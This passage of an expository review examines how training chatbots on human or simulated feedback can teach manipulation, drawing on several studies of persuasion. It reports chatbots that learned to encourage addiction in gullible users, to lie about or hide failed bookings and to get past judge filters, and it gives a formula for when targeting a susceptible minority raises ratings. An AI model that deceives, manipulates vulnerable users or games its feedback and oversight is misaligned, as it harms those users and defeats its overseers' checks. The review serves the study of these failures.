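Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that richer noise models, such as those with parameters for each rater and each item, could account for the inconsistencies. They accept that such models exist, but reply that a single noise model treats a response that reflects no preference like one that is informative under a particular wording. Extra parameters could account for the interface's effect only if the developers had varied the interface.

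Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, gave 360 people one of six rating or ranking interfaces for judging text summaries and image colours. They recommend showing several options at once and letting people indicate how far apart the options are, because people are poor at absolute ratings and pairwise choices carry little information. They argue that measuring preferences is first a problem of interface design, then one of modelling.

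The chatbot's answers usually can't change the interface, just as they can't change how tired a rater is at the start of a session, so the chatbot has no incentive to influence it. But the interface can still change how much the chatbot gains from a misleading answer, for example by letting raters check a quotation.

### Designing the procedure to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell sees an opportunity in how easily raters are swayed. Even a perfect model of how people choose might be too complicated to learn from, so developers could design the procedure to make people's choices fit a simpler one. They could also collect choices under two procedures and combine them. With a lottery, for example, choices based on partial return would show that winning is better than losing, and choices based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

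The results partly support this. The learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often when raters saw the figures, and also with several of the changes that developers could use in practice. But the figures came from the true rewards, which nobody has when people rate a chatbot. The training and rewording methods don't need the true rewards, but their effects were less consistent.

Making people conform to a model doesn't guarantee better learning either. Raters trained to follow partial return did so, but a system that learned from their choices using the partial-return model often drove badly. The data had too few pairs in which one path reached the destination early. Such pairs help determine a constant that partial return otherwise leaves unspecified. Adding 50 of them with computer-generated labels improved the results.

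The partial-return model learned well from people trained to follow regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mismatch. Hatgis-Kessell explains that the system then learns how far each action falls short of the best one available and treats that as the reward. The mistake can be harmless, because choosing the highest-scoring actions still leads to good driving.

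Developers also have to decide whether raters should follow a rule they don't fully accept. On a seven-point scale, people trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. In the driving game, the experimenters can check whether a rule leads to good deliveries. But for a chatbot's answers about politics or personal problems, a rule that makes raters more predictable may replace their judgement with the developer's. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a form of survey design, argue that companies disclose too little about their procedures for outsiders to assess such choices.

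## Simulated users, of whom a few are easily led

A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will compare its answers, so it can learn only what works on evaluators in general. Ordinary users write their own messages and often mention their worries and habits in them. A chatbot trained on their ratings could therefore learn to mislead only the users who would reward it for doing so.

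In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from users simulated by language models. They call a user "gameable" if the chatbot can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their addictions and thefts, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

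### Training on single verdicts

Most preference training needs two answers to the same prompt, but a user who clicks thumbs up has usually seen only one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from ratings of single answers. It makes answers with a thumbs up more likely and answers with a thumbs down less likely.

For each answer, let $r$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the chatbot is to write it than a fixed reference copy of the chatbot. Let $z$ be the average of $r$ over the chatbot's answers. Training tries to increase

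$$\sigma(\beta(r - z)) \text{ after a thumbs up}, \qquad \sigma(\beta(z - r)) \text{ after a thumbs down},$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer that is already much likelier than before has little more to gain. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1 here, controls how closely the chatbot stays to the reference copy.

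Williams and colleagues repeated the following round until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The chatbot holds thousands of conversations, each from a new starting situation.
2. A second model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. If it puts 60% of its probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reply scores 7.4.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth get a thumbs down.
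4. KTO trains the chatbot on those two groups, and the updated chatbot starts the next round.

They first asked the rating model for an occasional thumbs up or down, but models were very bad at giving feedback sparingly. In an early version of the experiment, they trained the chatbot only on its best-rated conversations. This gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably, so the findings don't seem to depend on KTO.

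### Four kinds of conversation

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. The same model wrote any follow-up messages from the users and rated the chatbot's replies, except in the action-advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did the rating because Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 starting situations, enough that the chatbot never saw the same one twice in training.

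| Setting | The user's situation | Why a harmful reply rates better | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Struggles with drinking, theft, overspending or a similar problem | The user wants encouragement to go on | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | The user dislikes errors and can't see this one | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
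| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Users who try it enjoy it and then rate the chatbot higher | To play down the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a politically charged question | The user prefers replies that match their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the chatbot behaved well in almost everything except some of its action advice. The highest-rated replies often went against its safety training, and it could find them only through random variation in its own answers. It still learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem thought of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to do it unnoticed.

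Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful, so the problem wasn't limited to Llama or to the smallest models. But all of these conversations were short, with one or two replies from the chatbot. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow manipulation over many exchanges.

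In the booking setting, the chatbot's instructions pointed out that the user couldn't see error messages and would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. Since this already showed that lying was possible, training only had to teach the chatbot that lying was rewarded.

### A gullible minority

In the first experiments, every user gave gameable feedback. That is least plausible in therapy, where many people would presumably prefer hard truths to encouragement they would later regret. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups.

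They did this with two sets of instructions. Claude wrote profiles that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and easy to convince, and the others as independent and able to make their own decisions. The chatbot saw these traits among its notes from earlier sessions. Separately, the rating model learned what each user wanted and rated from that user's point of view. In the overspending conversations, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others wanted to hear the opposite.

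As the share of gameable users fell to 2%, the chatbot still treated them about as harmfully as before, while behaving well with the rest. In two test conversations with a chatbot trained on 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. His profile was the same in both conversations except for one detail. The chatbot told him to take the drug when the profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when it described him as willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family.

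An online post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of conversations that can be gamed matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if text about Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training data. Similarly, 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000, which may well be enough for a model to learn what those users have in common.

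### When targeting pays

A chatbot can learn a cue from enough examples, but whether acting on the cue raises its ratings depends on how many other users show it. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and 90% of them show some cue, such as asking for reassurance. Out of 10,000 users, 200 are gameable and 180 of those show the cue. If 5% of the other 9,800 also show it, that adds 490 people, and a user with the cue is gameable with probability $180/670$, or about 0.27. If only 1% of the others show it, that adds 98 people, and the probability rises to $180/278$, or about 0.65.

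Now suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point.

| Share of other users who show the cue | Chance that a user with the cue is gameable | Average change in rating from a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | −0.46 |
| 1% | 0.65 | +0.29 |

Targeting pays only in the second case, although the gameable minority is the same size in both. In general, let $p$ be the gameable share, $t$ and $f$ the shares of gameable and other users who show the cue, $g$ the gain in rating and $l$ the loss. A harmful reply to users with the cue pays when

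$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{1 - p}{p} \times \frac{l}{g}.$$

If 2% of users are gameable and they reward a harmful reply as strongly as others punish it, giving that reply whenever the cue appears raises average reward only if the cue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. It is 18 times as common in the first case and 90 times in the second, so only the second case passes the threshold. Both would pass if 10% of users were gameable, which would lower the threshold to 9. Both would also pass at 2% if gameable users rewarded a harmful reply three times as strongly as others punished it, because the threshold would then be about 16.

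The cue in the main experiment was nearly perfect because Claude had instructions to give dependent traits to every gameable user and independent traits to everyone else. With $f$ near zero, targeting gameable users is worthwhile however few there are, which is probably why reducing their share to 2% made so little difference.

### Replacing the label

A chatbot that reads that someone is gullible hardly has to work anything out. Williams and colleagues therefore ran four more versions of the therapy experiment with other cues:

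- In the easy version, the chatbot had no notes about the user, but the opening message made it fairly clear which kind of user had written it. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes.
- In the hard version, the opening messages of the two groups were difficult to tell apart. The chatbot struggled when it had only one reply but had no trouble with two.
- In another version, the opening messages were identical, so only the user's later messages could help. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
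- In the last version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot again learned faster than with the original notes.

An explicit label was therefore unnecessary and may even have slowed the training. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" made the chatbot more careful at first, so it produced fewer harmful replies.

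But half the users in these versions were gameable. At that share, with equal gains and losses, any cue that is more common among gameable users is worth acting on. If only 2% of users were gameable, the colour cue would presumably still work, because it separated the groups cleanly. In the version with identical openings, however, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with users who were not gameable, assuming the rates of 75% and 20% stayed the same. Most of those users would give low ratings, so further training should make the chatbot more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the gameable share.

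The label also affected the measurements. GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful the conversations were, and it often didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless the label identified the user as gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that without the label, a chatbot's harm score could reach at most about 85%.

### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

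They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. In one version, it judged each conversation harmful or harmless. In another, it applied a long list of principles, and in a third, it scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

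In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking without mentioning the error, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let many of these replies through, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. A traveller would discover a false confirmation at the airport, but a user who has dropped the trip may never learn that anything went wrong.

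Filtering failed differently in the therapy setting. The judge caught most of the harmful conversations, and nearly all of them by the end of training, but the chatbot still became harmful, apparently by extrapolating from the conversations that remained. For example, a judge might accept both a reply that firmly warns a gambler and a sympathetic one that leaves out the warning. If gameable users prefer the sympathetic reply, training moves the chatbot in that direction, and it may go on to encourage gambling without ever having trained on a reply that did so. Removing every clearly harmful example can't prevent this, because the ratings also rank the acceptable ones.

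### Tests without the cue

Standard tests mostly missed the change. Two of them measured sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One measured how much the model's accuracy on quiz questions changed when a user suggested an answer. The other checked whether the model praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. A third test measured how often the model completed unfinished sentences with toxic text.

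Test scores changed little even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. The test questions contained no sign of a gullible user, so the chatbot gave its ordinary answers. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful, which could give a developer false confidence.

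An average over real conversations wouldn't reveal much either. If every gameable user received harmful replies and nobody else did, only 2% of all replies would be harmful. In the comments under the online post, one of the researchers guessed that test results would be much worse if every question included the gullible traits. Another suggestion was to regularly run cheap tests with each user's stored notes, which wouldn't require knowing the cue in advance. The reply was that this would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

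Reading the chatbot's reasoning could not replace such tests. Williams and colleagues asked the trained therapy chatbot to write out its motives before replying, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine. Only one of the chatbot's 20 replies advised against it, and in another the chatbot misread the notes as a warning that the user would die without the drug. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about motives. But a developer who looked only for open admissions of manipulation would have missed most of these cases.

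### Susceptibility written into the instructions

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their simulation are unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and risky behaviour doesn't reliably turn out well. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback of this kind, and they give several reasons to expect that some will. People like having their views confirmed, rate replies before the harm appears, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may even reward harmful replies on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training on real users' reactions raised positive feedback but also created ways to game that feedback.

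The targeting study had no human participants, because repeatedly deploying such chatbots would be costly and, with subjects like addiction, possibly unethical. It cites the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. That evidence is weaker than it looked in 2024, because the re-run has since cast doubt on the reading results. Micah Carroll, a joint first author of the targeting study, was one of the critics.

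The experimenters built in the susceptibility by instructing the rating model to want encouragement, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward such replies, or how strongly. It does show that training on those ratings overrode the chatbot's safety training, and that the chatbot learned to pick up on a cue that only one user in fifty showed. Most of the safeguards failed to prevent this.

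The written-in ratings also limit the kind of influence the therapy experiment can study. The simulated gambler wants approval from the start and rewards it, so the chatbot can get a better rating by catering to this harmful wish, without changing the gambler's mind. The favourite-colour version shows this especially clearly, since liking red wouldn't make someone easier to convince. The booking setting is closer to persuasion, because the rating there depends on a false belief that the chatbot can create.

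By the calculation above, for the defence to hold, the chatbot must also recognise the susceptible minority reliably enough, or that minority must reward harmful replies strongly enough, for their high ratings to outweigh the low ratings from people the chatbot misjudges.

Williams and colleagues expect less targeting of paid evaluators for the same reason. A model generally has no information about which evaluator will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on average. If 2% of evaluators would reward a harmful reply and the other 98% would penalize it just as strongly, the reply loses on average. Evaluators who hold their own conversations with a model before rating it are a partial exception, because their messages may reveal who is easily led. The argument also doesn't apply to weaknesses that most evaluators share, such as having too little time to check an answer.

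### Later work on audiences and vulnerable customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. Gains in performance consistently came with more harmful behaviour. This held on average for two training methods, though the size of the effect varied between models and tasks. So the pattern of better feedback and worse behaviour isn't confined to the four settings that Williams and colleagues chose.

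Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, looked for targeting in 15 models that they had not trained on anyone's feedback. They asked each model which of two options it would recommend to a customer, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher, then gave it a company's instruction to promote the other one. The customer's message contained either a sign of vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or its opposite. The researchers counted how often replies used that sentence to push the company's option, and subtracted how often they did so without the instruction.

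Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way. Across the nine open models, the instruction increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for other customers. The models typically presented the expense as a saving or an investment. They exploited customers who claimed to know little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot.

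The models were instructed to sell, so the study doesn't show that ratings would teach a model to pursue that goal. It does suggest that many models can already turn a personal disclosure into a sales argument, so training on ratings would not have to teach that skill from scratch. But GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini used money trouble as a sales argument less often than financial comfort, and in one case advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it had been told to sell.

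### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users deal with the same customer-service chatbot on 165 airline and retail tasks. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the ratings in the action-advice experiment, scored 72.1.

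The simulated users were too easy to deal with. They gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The chatbot completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

Simulated users also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the chatbot much higher for being humanlike and higher for willingness to use it again. Adding a point to every rating would not have affected the experiments by Williams and colleagues, which assigned a thumbs up or down by rank. The bias matters if it favours some replies over others. For example, a real traveller might resent being talked out of a trip, while a cooperative simulated one would not.

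Other comparisons are more favourable. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when testing assistants over several turns, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) finds similarities and significant differences between simulated and human users. A simulator can be good enough to compare two assistants and still be wrong about who would give in to bad advice.

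In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, GPT-4o followed a hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and language models then predicted how far each person's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the real changes at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently predicted too much change or too little. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in how far people's beliefs moved. Scores from automatic detectors of manipulative language didn't correlate with the real changes. A judge model may therefore be poor at telling which conversations influence someone.

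Simulated people are also too predictable from their profiles. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three surveys in which 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea had judged false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. They had language models answer as each person, given that person's background, attitudes and social contacts. These traits explained between 58% and 87% of the variation in the simulated answers, but only between 4% and 23% in the real ones. The simulated answers depended heavily on well-known predictors such as trust in science and little on social contacts. Real answers also contain random variation that no profile could predict.

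In a simulated population, a stated trait can identify nearly everyone who will respond a certain way. Among real people, selecting on the same trait would miss many susceptible users and include many who aren't susceptible. This brings $t$ and $f$ in the targeting calculation closer together and can leave no net benefit from targeting a small minority. However, a chatbot may have better cues than a survey profile because it can see how a user reacts to its first reply.

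## How much susceptibility varies between people, topics and countries

In the simulated therapy conversations, the experimenters decided which 2% of users would reward harmful advice. A chatbot could gain from singling out some real users only if people differ in how easily an answer sways them and their messages reveal the difference. Most experiments with real people report only an average, and measure neither how much people differ nor whether their messages reveal it.

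### Average, spread and predictability

Let $\tau_i$ be the change in person $i$'s rating when a chatbot gives a misleading answer instead of an honest one. Its average over everyone is $\bar{\tau}$, and its standard deviation, which measures the spread, is $\sigma$. The chatbot guesses each person's $\tau_i$ from the conversation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the guesses and the true values. Suppose the chatbot misleads only the share $q$ of people with the highest guesses. If guesses and effects both follow a bell curve, these people's ratings change on average by

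$$\bar{\tau} + k_q\,\rho\,\sigma,$$

where $k_q$ is about 2.4 for the top 2% of people and 1.8 for the top 10%.

If misleading answers lose one point on average and $\sigma$ is also one point, targeting the top 2% gives a net gain once $\rho$ is above about 0.41. If $\sigma$ is only half a point, $\rho$ must be above 0.83. If everyone responds alike, guessing doesn't help. The earlier calculation with cues covers a different case, in which a distinct minority responds differently from everyone else.

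Randomised experiments measure the average effect, $\bar{\tau}$, well, but they rarely measure how much the effect varies between people, $\sigma$, because each person usually gets only one of the two treatments. An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved 100 points and the rest didn't move.

### Policy, money and health

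The broadest comparison across topics is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Its 10,101 participants were spread across nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India).

Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to show how far they supported a policy, how they would split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then read six static cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. It was also instructed to use manipulative tactics for half of these people, and not to deceive anyone or invent facts for the other half.

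The table shows the percentage of people starting on the other side who crossed the midpoint, based on the published counts. The figures in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards, where the odds are the share who crossed divided by the share who didn't.

| Domain | Static cards | Chatbot with a covert goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
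| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

Actions changed less than beliefs. The share of people who invested a real bonus in their chosen funds rose from 52% with the cards to 60% and 62% with the two chatbots. Petition signing on the policy questions rose from 34% to 39% and 40%. Donations and the two health actions didn't change significantly. The health actions were asking to consult an adviser and giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

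The largest odds ratio in the study, 4.76, is for strengthening a belief about finance, meaning that people who already leaned towards the promoted fund moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The ratio is large because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of such beliefs, compared with 47% and 58% for the cards on the other two topics. The manipulative chatbot strengthened 49% in finance, fewer than in policy (56%) or health (59%), so the ratio doesn't show that people are easiest to sway about money. The figures for changing sides are better evidence that people were more open to influence on finance, since the chatbots' own success rates were highest there.

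The model's behaviour may also differ between domains. Participants rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and much less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on health made it less engaging.

The policy results show how little an average reveals about how much people differ. With only a covert goal, the chatbot moved 46% of opponents across the midpoint, and the cards moved 31%. Allowing for rounding, at least 14% of opponents would therefore have crossed after talking to the chatbot but not after reading the cards. That share could be as high as 46% if the chatbot and the cards persuade entirely different people.

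### Three countries

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American groups differed in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate.

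Akbulut and colleagues pooled the three conditions for these tests and give no separate effect size for each country, so the differences between countries include people who only read cards. Indian participants may sign more petitions whoever asks them. The policies also differed, with farm subsidies among the Indian topics and tax breaks for private schools among the British ones. Researchers would have to compare the chatbot with the cards within each country to tell whether it sways people more in one than in another. Still, the results suggest that researchers shouldn't assume findings from Britain or America will hold elsewhere.

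### Manipulative tactics and success

A language model acting as judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The two chatbots still didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. But the instructions made the chatbot more effective at strengthening beliefs about finance, and at strengthening and reversing preferences about health.

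People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned some group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations are weak evidence about cause, because a chatbot may turn to fear when someone is already resisting. The judge was also 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of borderline ones, and such errors would tend to hide real relationships.

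Ratings wouldn't have exposed the manipulation either. On policy, participants rated the manipulative chatbot 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other one 4.25, though they rated the manipulative one somewhat less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

### Whether tailoring a message helps

If people respond to different appeals, a message tailored to one person should persuade that person better than a generic one. Experiments that compare tailored and generic messages therefore test whether people differ in this way and whether the available information about them is enough to tell which appeals work on whom. They don't directly measure who is easiest to sway, since two people can be equally persuadable by different arguments.

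In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for particular personalities or moral outlooks. Across 1,788 participants, the effect of matching the message to the person was in the expected direction in 30 of 33 tests and statistically significant in 20. The effect largely persisted when people knew that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

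In their most realistic test, 297 people saw advertisements written for the most distinctive trait in their personality profile, which came from an earlier survey. People whose first advertisement was tailored said they would spend $117 more on a weekend in Rome than those whose first advertisement was generic. A similar test with advertisements for trainers found no significant difference. All the outcomes were ratings or stated intentions, and the effects were usually stronger on ratings.

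*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality.

Results from conversations are mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of winning greater agreement. Without them, its odds were 22% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts, which isolates the effect of tailoring, was only just significant ($p = 0.04$).

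A far larger study found much less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of tailoring:

- putting the person's initial view, and their reasons for it, into the model's instructions;
- training the model on conversations that included such information, along with nine facts about each person;
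- giving the same information to a reward model that picked the replies.

Together these added 0.43 points to persuasion on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discuss a similar disagreement over their earlier finding that demographic tailoring didn't help. Their critics attributed this result to the use of simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts reply that campaigns can actually obtain demographic facts, and that they had measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several of the studies their critics cited. They don't claim that tailoring can never work.

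The ratings that Matz and colleagues collected are closer to the signal used in training on human feedback than the attitude changes measured in the larger study. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that people's evaluations of an agent need not match its effect on their attitudes or behaviour. Someone may like a tailored message without changing their mind, and a thumbs up records only that they liked it. Tailoring could therefore help earn good ratings even if it does little to change political opinions.

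### Facts, persuasion training and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found larger gains from methods that were the same for everyone. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

The reward-model method resembles RLHF but uses changes in belief instead of ratings. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's belief. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to move belief the most. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this selects among a model's replies without changing the model. The method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models and about 0.6 to that of commercial ones. The small model Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6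 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Asking for facts caused a larger drop in some of the most persuasive models. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% with other instructions.

The false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. But selecting a system for persuasiveness doesn't discourage falsehoods that people fail to notice. In experiments with 6,923 people, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. People's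 feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Traits that predict who is swayed

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a study from the MIT Media Lab, tested several traits that might protect people from deceptive explanations. In the study, 1,192 Americans rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong, and some participants also saw a short explanation from GPT-3. A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32.

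Cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer, made no significant difference. The researchers measured it with only three questions, so they could have missed a modest effect. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a verdict without an explanation, but trust didn't significantly increase the extra effect of adding one. The participants answered the trust questions after the task, so being persuaded may also have increased their trust.

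People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the headline experiment, also reports that people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more easily misled. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less effective when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given.

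Other studies cast doubt on trust as a predictor. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), neither general trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who reversed a moral judgement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), neither trust nor knowledge about AI predicted persuasion.

A questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion did little better. Jones and colleagues gave one to the people whom an AI adviser tried to persuade, and its scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to the results. The part that measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking was more useful. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 percentage points harder to persuade. If that relationship is linear, the 2% who enjoy such thinking least would be about nine points easier to persuade than average. That difference is noticeable,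 but much smaller than the one between gameable and other users in the simulation.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener changed the AI's advantage over human persuaders, and two did so significantly. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to the position and 3.7 among those already fairly favourable, who had less room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4). These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they would not show whether a trait makes someone easier for both to persuade.

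### Recognising a susceptible person in conversation

A chatbot can often infer such characteristics without a questionnaire. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in a Reddit debating forum over four months. The accounts adapted their replies to the gender, age, ethnicity and political views they inferred from people's earlier posts. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) cites earlier work in which inferred beliefs and personality traits improved predictions of who would be persuaded in online debates.

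Inferring a person's traits is easier than predicting how that person will respond. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their views on subjects such as weight-loss drugs before and after reading three online comments. Language models received the same comments and each person's initial view, demographic details and personality scores, but struggled to predict the new view.

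Shen and colleagues found correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between predicted and real belief change, a range that includes the 0.41 threshold in the example above. But that threshold assumes a spread as large as the average loss, which nobody has measured for ratings. The models in that study also made their predictions after the conversation ended, whereas a chatbot has to choose its reply during it.

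In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the characteristics that mattered were a person's starting position and knowledge of the issue. Both often come up in conversation, and both vary by topic. Someone who knows little about pensions may be well informed about vaccines, so the people who are easiest to sway on one topic needn't be the easiest to sway on another. A general label such as "gullible" would then be a poor guide for a chatbot, and cues about what the person thinks and knows about the topic would be better.

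## What real users reward when their reactions are counted

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes may reward different things than people in an experiment do. Companies can count the replies their users approve of and train a model to earn more approval. A few have published the results.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. They do so for only about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a team at Meta turned these hearts into a training reward.

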